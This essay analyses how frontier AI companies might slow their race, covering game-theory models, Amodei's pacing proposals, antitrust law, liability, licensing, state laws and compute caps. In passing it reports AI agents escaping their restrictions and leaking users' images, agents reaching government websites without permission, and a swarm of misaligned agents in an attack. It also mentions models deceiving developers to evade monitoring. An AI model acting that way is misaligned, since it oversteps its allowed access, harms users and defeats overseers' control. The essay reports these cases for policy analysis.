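| Both firms race from the start | 3.45 |
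| The leader paces until the rival catches up, then both race | 3.40 |
| The leader paces until the rival catches up, then both pace | 3.70 |

So the leader should slow down only if it expects its rival to slow down too after catching up.

Once the firms are level, a simple rule can keep them pacing. Both pace until one speeds up, after which both race forever. Pacing is worth 4.0 years of profit and racing is worth 3.45, so a firm that broke the rule would be worse off. The threat to race forever is believable because racing is the best response to a rival that races, at least while the danger stays below the upper cutoff.

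This result has three caveats. The firms in the model lose only their profits in a disaster, so they may accept a risk that the public would not. A 4 percent yearly risk, which is too low to make these firms pace, adds up to about a one-in-three chance of disaster over a decade. An agreement can also come too late, because a leader already far above the safety threshold does better by racing on than by waiting years for safety to catch up. Finally, the firms in the model always know where the threshold is, which no real AI company does.

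Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If the risk above the threshold were constant, and the threshold rose at three-quarters of full speed instead of half, the cutoffs would fall from 5 and 10 percent to 2.5 and 5 percent.

### Two earlier ideas

OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be the project having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." This promise would end a race without anyone slowing down. But OpenAI would have to admit that a rival was both ahead and trustworthy, which is hard to imagine while the leading companies are roughly level.

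In a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer announced such a pause. Elon Musk signed the letter and founded xAI the same year.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because developers would not have known what to do with the time. Models were too weak to act as agents or seriously deceive anyone, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This fits the Fudenberg and Koh model, in which waiting is worthwhile only if safety advances in the meantime.

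### The attempt of 2026

In June, Anthropic said it would spend the coming months bringing together governments, researchers and rival companies to work out whether a coordinated slowdown was practical, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Some skeptics saw the company's warnings about self-improving AI as a business strategy.

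The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed in July. It called for developing the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but did not call for a slowdown itself. Unusually, the 1,171 signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, all of whom would have a say in whether their companies joined an agreement. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing such tools themselves, "even before the USG [US government] gets involved". By September, 1,386 people had signed.

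On September 4, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws urged AI companies to work together to eliminate the risk that their race to develop AI will cause a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

Amodei's first essay came out on September 12. He gave two reasons for writing it. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. His plan had three steps:

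1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer admits them, as Anthropic committed to do whether or not others did.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

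The steps don't have to happen in that order. Pacing, in Amodei's sense, also requires outsiders to confirm that each company has taken enough time to align and safeguard its models.

Sam Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). He said that the shift toward safety would mean giving something up but was worth it (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). Musk and Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, also expressed support. Such endorsements are easy to make, but they can still help in a stag hunt by making each company somewhat more confident that the others will cooperate.

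On September 29, the companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for outside evaluators, as Amodei's first step does. The accord evidently did not settle his second step, because two months later he was asking Congress to legislate on the pace of development. He was also still asking for a law on evaluators, which suggests he did not think the accord was enough to guarantee them.

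In October, a draft bill by Anthropic leaked, and AI safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had promised to revise the bill.

### A speed limit or a ceiling

On November 30, Amodei published a second essay, with five principles for a federal law. One would require companies to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. The others were testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier in general. He wanted federal law to be mainly a floor, leaving states free to go further in most areas.

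The speed limit would require a company to wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, as Anthropic has required of itself. Without a waiting period, a model could start work on its successor the day it was ready, and that successor could do the same. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, compared with Anthropic's 14, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He called the 14-day wait an experiment and said it might get longer.

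If a company produces a new frontier model every 90 days and the wait adds its full length to each cycle, a 14-day wait would slow the company by about 13 percent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would slow it by 40 to 50 percent. In practice the effect would be smaller, since researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

A few hours after the essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal. They suggested limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising the limit as confidence in safety methods grew. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026) notes that the plan had less detail than Amodei's and didn't mention a role for government. Altman and Brockman argued for shared standards because a more cautious company would otherwise be at a disadvantage.

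To enforce a limit on model capability, companies would need a common way to measure it. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between developers and doesn't fully capture the gains from letting a model reason step by step. OpenAI's figures also come from its internal code, so nobody outside the company can check them.

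A waiting period is much easier to verify, because an evaluator only has to compare two dates in a company's records. But Anthropic's rule applies to a model that "advances the frontier", so a company could try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements and declaring that none of them counted. The evaluator would then have to measure capability after all.

The companies had not yet settled on a method for slowing down. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman described to employees three proposals the industry had discussed. It adds that getting all the frontier developers to agree on one would probably not be easy.

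### What the companies have done

| Company | What it endorsed | What it has done |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All three steps, and a wait of 60 to 90 days | Admitted evaluators, delayed training, adopted a 14-day wait, paused general releases |
| OpenAI | Evaluators and a rising ceiling | Paused training in August and September |
| Google | A slower pace and the accord | Apparently no comparable delay |

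Anthropic said it would extend its training delay past January if its safety work wasn't ready, and would keep general releases paused until it could improve the filters that detect misuse. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities research to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leaders, were to follow. The transfers may be the best sign that Anthropic is serious, because rebuilding a research team takes longer than canceling a delay.

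OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack came before Amodei's essay. Heath (2026) reported it on August 18 in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In September, after several more incidents, the company paused again, stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models. It said this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. In one incident, an agent exploited a gap in its internet restrictions to reach public chatbot services, and users' images leaked. In others, agents accessed government websites without permission.

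Google's position is less clear. It endorsed a slower pace, but the day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited the latest leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement, the process Amodei wants to limit.

None of these steps shows that an agreement works. OpenAI had reason to stop whatever its rivals did, because its own agents had repeatedly escaped. Anthropic says no security incident prompted its delay, which makes its restraint more impressive, but it also acted alone. In the Fudenberg and Koh model, cooperation depends on how each firm responds to the other, so better evidence would be a company that slowed down because a rival had, or one that caught up with a slower leader and then chose not to pass it.

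### How embedded evaluators would check

Companies can't respond to a rival's cheating until they notice it. In the version of their model where noticing takes time, Fudenberg and Koh assume that the cheating company keeps whatever lead it builds before its rivals notice.

Their formulas show how much secrecy an agreement can survive. With the numbers from the earlier case, but with a constant risk for any model above the safety threshold, the limits are:

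| Danger of racing, per year | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 5.2 percent | 2 months |
| 6 percent | 10 months |
| 7 percent | 2 years |
| 9 percent | 6 years |

If the danger is high, the firms have so much to lose from a race that even long secrecy doesn't tempt them. If it is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile, they need to find out about cheating within weeks. So evaluators would make the most difference when companies agree that AI is dangerous but only moderately so. (Below 5 percent, no amount of inspection helps, because firms would rather race.)

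Amodei describes the evaluators as the key to verifying any promise about pace. They would check that a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains models as well as the finished models. Judging by the model, rivals also have to learn what the evaluators find, because an evaluator who discovers that a company has doubled its speed but can tell only that company does not shorten the lag.

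That conflicts with the secrecy that led Anthropic to redact METR's November report. As a compromise, evaluators could publish a short answer to an agreed question, such as whether the company waited the promised number of days, and keep the technical details private.

Evaluators also don't have to catch a cheat at once. If they have a 30 percent chance of noticing hidden acceleration each month, they will take on average a little over three months to find it. That would be fast enough in the 6 percent row but too slow in the 5.2 percent row.

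### Why slowing down together may be illegal

American competition law is the main legal obstacle to Amodei's second step. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement among competitors to produce less as one of the worst kinds because, like price fixing, it gives customers less for their money. Most other agreements are legal if their benefits to competition outweigh the harm.

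An agreement to slow AI development could count as a limit on output even if every company kept selling its current models. Subscribers pay partly for improvements, so if rivals agree to improve more slowly, customers get less for the same price. Regulators have challenged similar agreements among carmakers. In 1969, the US Justice Department sued American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required.

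Unlike those carmakers, who held back a technology that protected the public, AI companies would be holding back one that might endanger it. But a good motive may not be a defence. In 1978, the US Supreme Court heard the case of a professional association of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The association argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings, but the Court rejected any defence based on the idea that competition itself is harmful. That ruling is a problem for AI companies, because the case for pacing is that competition makes them careless.

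### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, four paying users of AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in Northern California, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). The suit, Buist v. Anthropic, alleges that the companies reduced the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions by agreeing to slow AI development. It is a proposed class action, so a judge must approve the class before the four can represent other subscribers.

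The plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that these include Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. Together, the two remarks could suggest that the companies knew they needed permission and went ahead without it. But Amodei's remark can also support the defence, since a company that asks for permission to coordinate may not have started yet.

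The complaint's main weakness is that companies may legally do the same thing at the same time if each decides for itself. Since a 2007 Supreme Court ruling, plaintiffs have had to allege facts that point to an actual agreement, not just parallel behaviour. The Hugging Face attack gave every company its own reason to be more careful. Altman clearly promised to match only one step, admitting evaluators, which doesn't restrict output. The plaintiffs' best evidence may be that the leaders spoke so soon after one another and referred to each other's plans.

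Even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because American law triples the damages in successful antitrust suits. Suppose 50 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a slowdown makes the service worth 5 percent less to them for six months. The loss is $300 million, and the companies would owe $900 million. A company's lawyers might well advise it not to discuss the pace of training with rivals at all.

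Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. US law generally protects joint lobbying, even for a law that would reduce competition, so seeking legislation is legally safer for the companies than a private pact. If Congress ordered every developer to wait 60 days, the companies wouldn't need an agreement with each other.

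### Exemptions and cooperation without one

The Trump administration responded to the request for an exemption by accusing the leading companies of "moat-digging", meaning trying to keep competitors out. The accusation fits some forms of pacing better than others. Common safety standards can protect large companies, because a $50 million test is a small expense for Anthropic but more than a start-up can afford. A limit on how fast the leaders advance would instead help the companies behind them catch up. But it could also reduce competition among the leaders, letting them spend less on training while charging the same prices.

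An exemption would also let companies sign a contract with fines for breaking it. Courts won't enforce an illegal agreement, so today the only deterrent to breaking a pact would be the threat that everyone starts racing again. Fines would matter most if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which trust and inspection aren't enough.

An American waiver wouldn't cover other countries, however. Constantin pointed out in September that Europe has no equivalent authority that the companies could ask.

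Much useful cooperation may need no antitrust exemption. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from testing safety jointly, sharing information and pooling resources, even when doing so is clearly beneficial. He also argues that policy could accommodate such cooperation without giving up the core principles of competition law. A 1984 US law already requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research ventures, and companies that notify the government in advance do not face triple damages. Companies can also ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it would challenge a plan. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety problems without an exemption.

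The risk probably rises roughly in this order:

| Form of cooperation | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|
| A company delays a model or admits evaluators on its own | Very low, as there is no agreement |
| Companies share reports of dangerous incidents | Low, if they leave out prices and product plans |
| Companies test one another's models or pool safety research | Low to moderate |
| Companies agree on safety standards for release | Moderate, and higher if the standards exclude smaller rivals |
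| Companies agree on training speeds or release dates | High |

The forms near the top don't directly slow any company down, but they can make it easier for each company to slow down by itself. A shared incident report, for example, may convince several companies of the same danger. Evaluators' reports could do more, because showing how fast each company is working would shorten the lag that makes cheating attractive. If rivals told each other this directly, a court might see it as a step toward collusion. There would probably be less risk if an independent evaluator published the same information for everyone, including regulators and customers.

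## Can liability, licensing and audits change what a company gains by hurrying?

An agreement between rivals works only if each expects the others to keep it, but a law can make hurrying less profitable whatever the rivals do. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a company gained 1 by hurrying, so a penalty of more than 1 would make it better off being careful, even if its rival hurried.

### Making companies pay for harm

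Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. Suppose that releasing a model a month early earns a company $1 billion and adds a 1 percent chance of a disaster that does $500 billion in damage. The expected harm is 0.01 × $500 billion = $5 billion, so a company that had to pay for all of it would wait. But if the company can pay at most $50 billion before it goes bankrupt, its expected cost is only $0.5 billion, and it would still gain by releasing early.

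Economists call such a company "judgment-proof". In this example, liability would deter it only if it had more than $100 billion to lose. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth far more than that, but much of their value rests on future profits and could vanish in a disaster before any victim collected. Even a company worth that much can be judgment-proof if the disaster is large enough. A 0.05 percent chance of $50 trillion in damage is an expected harm of $25 billion, but owners with $1 trillion at stake have an expected loss of only $0.5 billion.

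One fix is to require insurance before release. If the company must carry $150 billion of cover, and the insurer knows that haste adds a 1 percent risk, the premium rises by about $1.5 billion and the company waits. Cover smaller than the whole damage can therefore be enough, provided the insurer notices the haste. If it charges the same premium either way, the company can hurry at the insurer's expense. Noticing haste might take the kind of access that embedded evaluators have.

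AI developers may be unable to buy enough insurance to cover a catastrophe. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against five AI developers, Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. The American nuclear industry has a partial solution. Plant operators must buy private insurance and also pay into a shared pool after a serious accident at any plant, which gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. In return, the law caps their liability, so they still don't bear the full cost of the worst accidents.

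Punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish and deter, are another possible fix. Suppose that the early release also adds a 10 percent chance of a small accident that does $100 million in damage. If a court would make the company pay more than $5 billion for the small accident, an amount it could afford, the total expected cost of hurrying would exceed $1 billion. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed using punitive damages this way after near misses. However, the US Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. At that limit, the company would pay $1 billion in total for the small accident. This adds only $0.1 billion to the expected cost, so the company would still hurry.

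These figures also hold only if the victims win in court. They would have to prove that the model caused the harm, which is hard if an attacker also used textbooks or several companies' models. In an ordinary negligence case, they must also show that the company was careless and that more care would probably have prevented the harm. In the earlier example, each week of testing has a 10 percent chance of exposing a flaw. Four more weeks would have had only a 34 percent chance of finding it, so a company that skipped four weeks, or even six, could truthfully argue that they probably wouldn't have helped. Strict liability removes this defence because a company pays whether or not it was careless, but victims still have to trace the harm to the model.

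Even perfect liability wouldn't end a race, because the prize would still go to whoever came first. If the extra month decided who led the market and was worth $10 billion, the company would hurry and accept an expected liability bill of $5 billion. Much of its gain, though, would come from rivals rather than from any benefit to the public. In Gan's model, ending the contest for the prize reduced the risk more than making each lab take full account of the danger it created.

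### Making companies ask permission

Licensing requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a model. Nobody has to wait for a disaster or prove what caused it, and a company can't profit from skipping a test if it can't sell an untested model.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed regulating frontier AI roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Outside testers would check every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks in those areas. The testers could work for a public agency or for private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. Amodei also wanted safeguards against political favoritism, since officials could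 otherwise use this power to punish a company they disliked.

A licensing test can make careful work faster than hurrying if failing it causes a long enough delay. Suppose hurrying saves a company a month but raises its chance of failing the test from 10 to 30 percent. If a failure delays the license by two months, the higher risk adds 0.4 months on average, so hurrying still saves time. If a failure delays it by six months, the higher risk adds 1.2 months on average, so a careful company gets its license sooner on average.

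Amodei's June proposal would require a license to release a model, but a company can stay in the race with a model it never releases. He lists automated research as a danger, but blocking a release doesn't stop that research because it happens inside the company. The waiting period he proposed in November would address this gap.

Amodei himself raises two common objections, that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs and that a technology's effects may be hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. He therefore supported only transparency laws at first, but he now thinks the dangers are clear enough to test for. Private testers might have more expertise than a government agency, but if developers could choose and pay them, the testers might compete by being lenient.

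Regulatory approval can also be slow. Amodei complains that it typically takes seven to eight years for drugs. A frontier model can be out of date within months. People who want AI to slow down may welcome some delay, but a regulator that had to approve every update could also delay the repair of a dangerous flaw.

Licensing may also protect companies already in the market, as common safety standards can. A high compute threshold would exempt most small companies from licensing, but not one trying to catch up with the leaders. The same barrier might reduce racing if Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are right about the effect of having fewer competitors.

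A license is a weak restraint on a company in a hurry if that company does most of the checking itself. Boeing developed its 737 MAX under pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo, and the FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

### What the state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have chosen disclosure over licensing. The main duties in their laws fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models exceed a compute threshold. The table draws on *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025), *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* (Cybersecurity Law Report) and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), which compares the three laws.

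| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| **Published safety framework** | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| **Deadline for reporting a critical incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Independent audit** | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
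| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

None of the requirements in the table limits how fast a company may develop AI. New York requires a large developer to file a statement before it develops or deploys a frontier model there, but the statement covers contact details and ownership and is not a request for permission. In California and Illinois, a developer must publish a report on a new model's risks before or at the same time as it releases the model, so the report need not delay the release.

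SB 53 could affect speed indirectly. A large developer must comply with its own framework, so if Anthropic wrote its 14-day wait into that document, breaking the promise could violate state law. But the company could change the framework if it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Requiring publication gives the public a record of weakened promises, but it may also discourage companies from making strict ones.

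The fines are too small to change the decision in the liability example, where the company gains a thousand times more than $1 million by hurrying. Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, and victims can't sue under New York's, according to IRMI, an insurance-training company. Victims may still be able to sue under ordinary liability law.

These laws can do more by changing what outsiders know. In the earlier example, the $4 million safety practice would become worth adopting if an audit raised from 30 to 50 percent the chance that customers and recruits would find out about it. Illinois requires a developer to publish a redacted copy of its audit within 30 days of receiving it. But the auditor checks compliance with the law and the company's internal controls, not whether the company is moving too fast, so a company whose framework allows two weeks of testing complies if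 it tests for two weeks.

Incident reports might show sooner that a developer is rushing, but California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most categories in the definition require death, injury or catastrophic harm. When a model escapes without hurting anyone, the incident counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Developers may therefore not have to report some near misses, which could be the best early evidence of rushing.

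In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. So these laws are probably better at keeping companies from dropping their existing precautions than at making them adopt expensive new ones.

### What Congress might do

Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by early December 2026, and the main proposals differ in strength and in how they treat state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft in the House that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House proposed in July, would set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan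 bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

A draft bill under negotiation in the Senate would go further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. By mid-September, the negotiators hadn't published any text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

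Preemption would make racing worse if Congress replaced the state laws with something weaker, but it could help if Congress replaced them with an effective power to block releases. The Trump administration has been trying to weaken state rules without waiting for Congress. The Justice Department set up a task force in January to challenge state AI laws and later joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms used in areas such as lending and hiring.

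Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Any bill the current Congress hasn't passed by then will lapse, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Two attempts to stop development

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently. Their September bill defines it as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill.

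Under the bill, some violations could lead to up to 20 years in prison. This avoids the judgment-proof problem, because an executive can go to prison even if the company can't pay for the damage. The definition of superintelligence would be harder to apply, since AI already exceeds people at some mental tasks and not at others. The bill was unlikely to pass in the Republican Congress. It may get more attention under the Democrats, but President Trump, who has resisted stronger oversight of AI, could veto it.

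The other attempt is the lawsuit that Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed in San Francisco on November 12 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models. They are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

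- having AI systems improve themselves recursively
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which in law means an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as its safety. They rely heavily on executives' warnings, including Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly".

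The nonprofits are asking for a court order rather than damages, so they don't need to wait for a catastrophe or worry about whether the companies could pay for one. The hacking claim looks the most conventional because breaking into computers is already illegal, though the plaintiffs would have to show that a company is responsible for what its agents did. No statute clearly forbids building AGI, so the claim against building it depends more on the judge accepting the nuisance argument or finding the practice unfair. No court had ruled on the case when Bot Mutiny described it the next day.

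With an order against all five companies, at least none of them would have to fear that the other four would keep going. In its own case, Florida has asked for a narrower order that would ban OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models after Florida's request and would not resume until it had more safeguards. The company's repeated security incidents were another reason to pause, so the lawsuit may not have been the cause. If a court restrained OpenAI alone, its rivals could use the time to overtake it. The subscribers in the antitrust case are suing four of the same five companies for allegedly agreeing to slow down.

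### Who is out of reach

A San Francisco judge can stop the five companies in the nonprofits' lawsuit but has no practical power over Moonshot or DeepSeek in China. Congress could reach somewhat further by requiring foreign developers to follow American rules if they want American customers. That requirement would have little effect on a developer that sells mainly at home or publishes its model's weights for anyone to download. A licensing law that delays only American developers would therefore reduce their lead over China.

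## Would a hard cap on training compute remove the prize of racing?

Liability and licensing make hurrying less profitable, but the first company to finish still wins the prize. A compute cap, which is a legal limit on training compute, could remove that prize. Suppose each generation of models takes ten times as much compute to train as the last, and the first company to train a new one wins most of the market. If the cap forbids everyone from training the next generation, no company can win that prize, and none has to fear that a rival will.

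A cap removes only the prize for being first to train at a larger scale. Companies could still compete to get more out of the compute they are allowed, and in 2026 they seem to have been getting a lot more out of a given amount of compute.

### Why compute is the usual target

Limiting what software can do worldwide looks almost impossible. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that limiting compute is much easier, because advanced AI needs so much of it.

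The next table shows roughly how many H100s (an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022) a developer would need to finish a training run in 100 days, assuming each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The price of about $31,000 per chip comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

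| Training compute | H100s for a 100-day run | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 3 | $90,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | $9 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | $900 million |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | $9 billion |

With their cooling, 29,000 H100s draw about 40 megawatts, as much as some 30,000 American homes, so they are hard to hide. They are also hard to make in secret, because Nvidia designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of Nvidia's, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest features. A few hundred chips are much easier to hide, so a cap is easiest to enforce when dangerous models need a great deal of compute.

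### Where the proposals set the limit

Miotti and Wasil published one of the first draft treaties in 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, noting that few people had tried to write concrete proposals. Two more detailed plans followed in 2025:

| | MIRI's draft agreement | *Keep the Future Human* |
|---|---|---|
| **Forbidden training runs** | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Above 10²⁷ FLOP |
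| **Duties below the cap** | Approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP | Registration from 10²⁵ FLOP |
| **Further training of a finished model** | At most 10²³ FLOP | Counts toward the model's total |
| **Running models** | Allowed, with monitoring of large groups of chips | At most 10²⁰ FLOP per second |
| **Enforcement** | A coalition led by the United States and China, using inspections, sanctions and, if necessary, disruption of forbidden projects | The US government first, covering companies that are based in the US, do business there or use chips made there |

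MIRI's draft also forbids anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities, and restricts research that would make AI more capable. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so they want the agreement to cover every country.

The two caps differ by a factor of a thousand. MIRI's would have prevented DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about four times the permitted compute. Aguirre's would have allowed most of Anthropic's recent models, which were well below it. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Vladimir Nesov, commenting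 on the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), points out that the largest ones, such as Fable and Mythos, may have taken more.

Other suggestions lie between the two caps. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP from the political scientist Robert Trager and others, and one of 10²⁵ from the campaign group PauseAI. (The review covers thresholds of every kind, so these need not be outright bans.)

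The main American proposals of 2026 focus on what models can do. Besides Sanders and Casar's proposed ban on superintelligence, three bills were under discussion in Congress in early December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department evaluate advanced models and give it the power to block dangerous ones. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before every release of an advanced model.

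### A cap or a price

A government could tax compute instead of capping it. Suppose a training run costs $3 billion and coming first with it is worth $20 billion. A tax that triples the cost to $9 billion still leaves a gain of $11 billion, so the company goes ahead. Only a tax of more than $17 billion would stop it, and officials who underestimated the prize would set the tax too low. A cap stops the run whatever the prize is worth. But a tax on every hour of chip use would also discourage experiments and heavy use of finished models, which a cap on single training runs would not restrict.

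*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that divide their spending between safety and performance. When the developers are equally matched, a higher price for compute makes the race safer if and only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does. For example, if halving everyone's compute would cut each developer's performance by 40 percent but its safety by only 20 percent, a higher price would make the race safer. If the percentages were reversed, it would make the race more dangerous.

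They also found that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely. This fits the Armstrong model, in which a bigger lead allows more safety. A cap tends to shrink the lead, since it prevents the developer with the most chips from using all of them on one model.

### How better methods wear down a cap

Better training methods weaken a cap over time, just as they weaken a compute threshold. If efficiency triples every year, a training run at the cap *t* years from now will match one that needs 3ᵗ times as much compute today. After three years, that is 27 times as much, so developers could legally train models that would have required breaking the cap when it took effect.

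MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is a hundred times lower than 10²⁶, the level that most of the year's Claude models stayed below. How long the cap would keep developers from matching a 10²⁶ run of today depends on the pace of efficiency gains:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until a 10²⁴ run matches a 10²⁶ run of today |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years |
| 9 times | 2.1 years |

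DeepSeek-R1 was trained with only four times the compute that MIRI's cap would allow. With training efficiency tripling each year, a developer could have trained an equally capable model within the cap by the spring of 2026. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that models trained at the limit would become more capable, perhaps much more, even before the agreement took effect.

A cap also gets harder to enforce as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, a run that now needs 29,000 H100s for 100 days would need about 1,100 after three years, and the total price of the chips would fall from $900 million to $33 million. The LessWrong writer backslashN finds McCandlish's disclosure worrying for this reason. Some plans for a slowdown would let companies publish their training methods because governments would be watching every cluster of chips large enough to use them. If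 frontier models need less compute than outsiders thought, smaller clusters that nobody watches may soon be large enough to train them.

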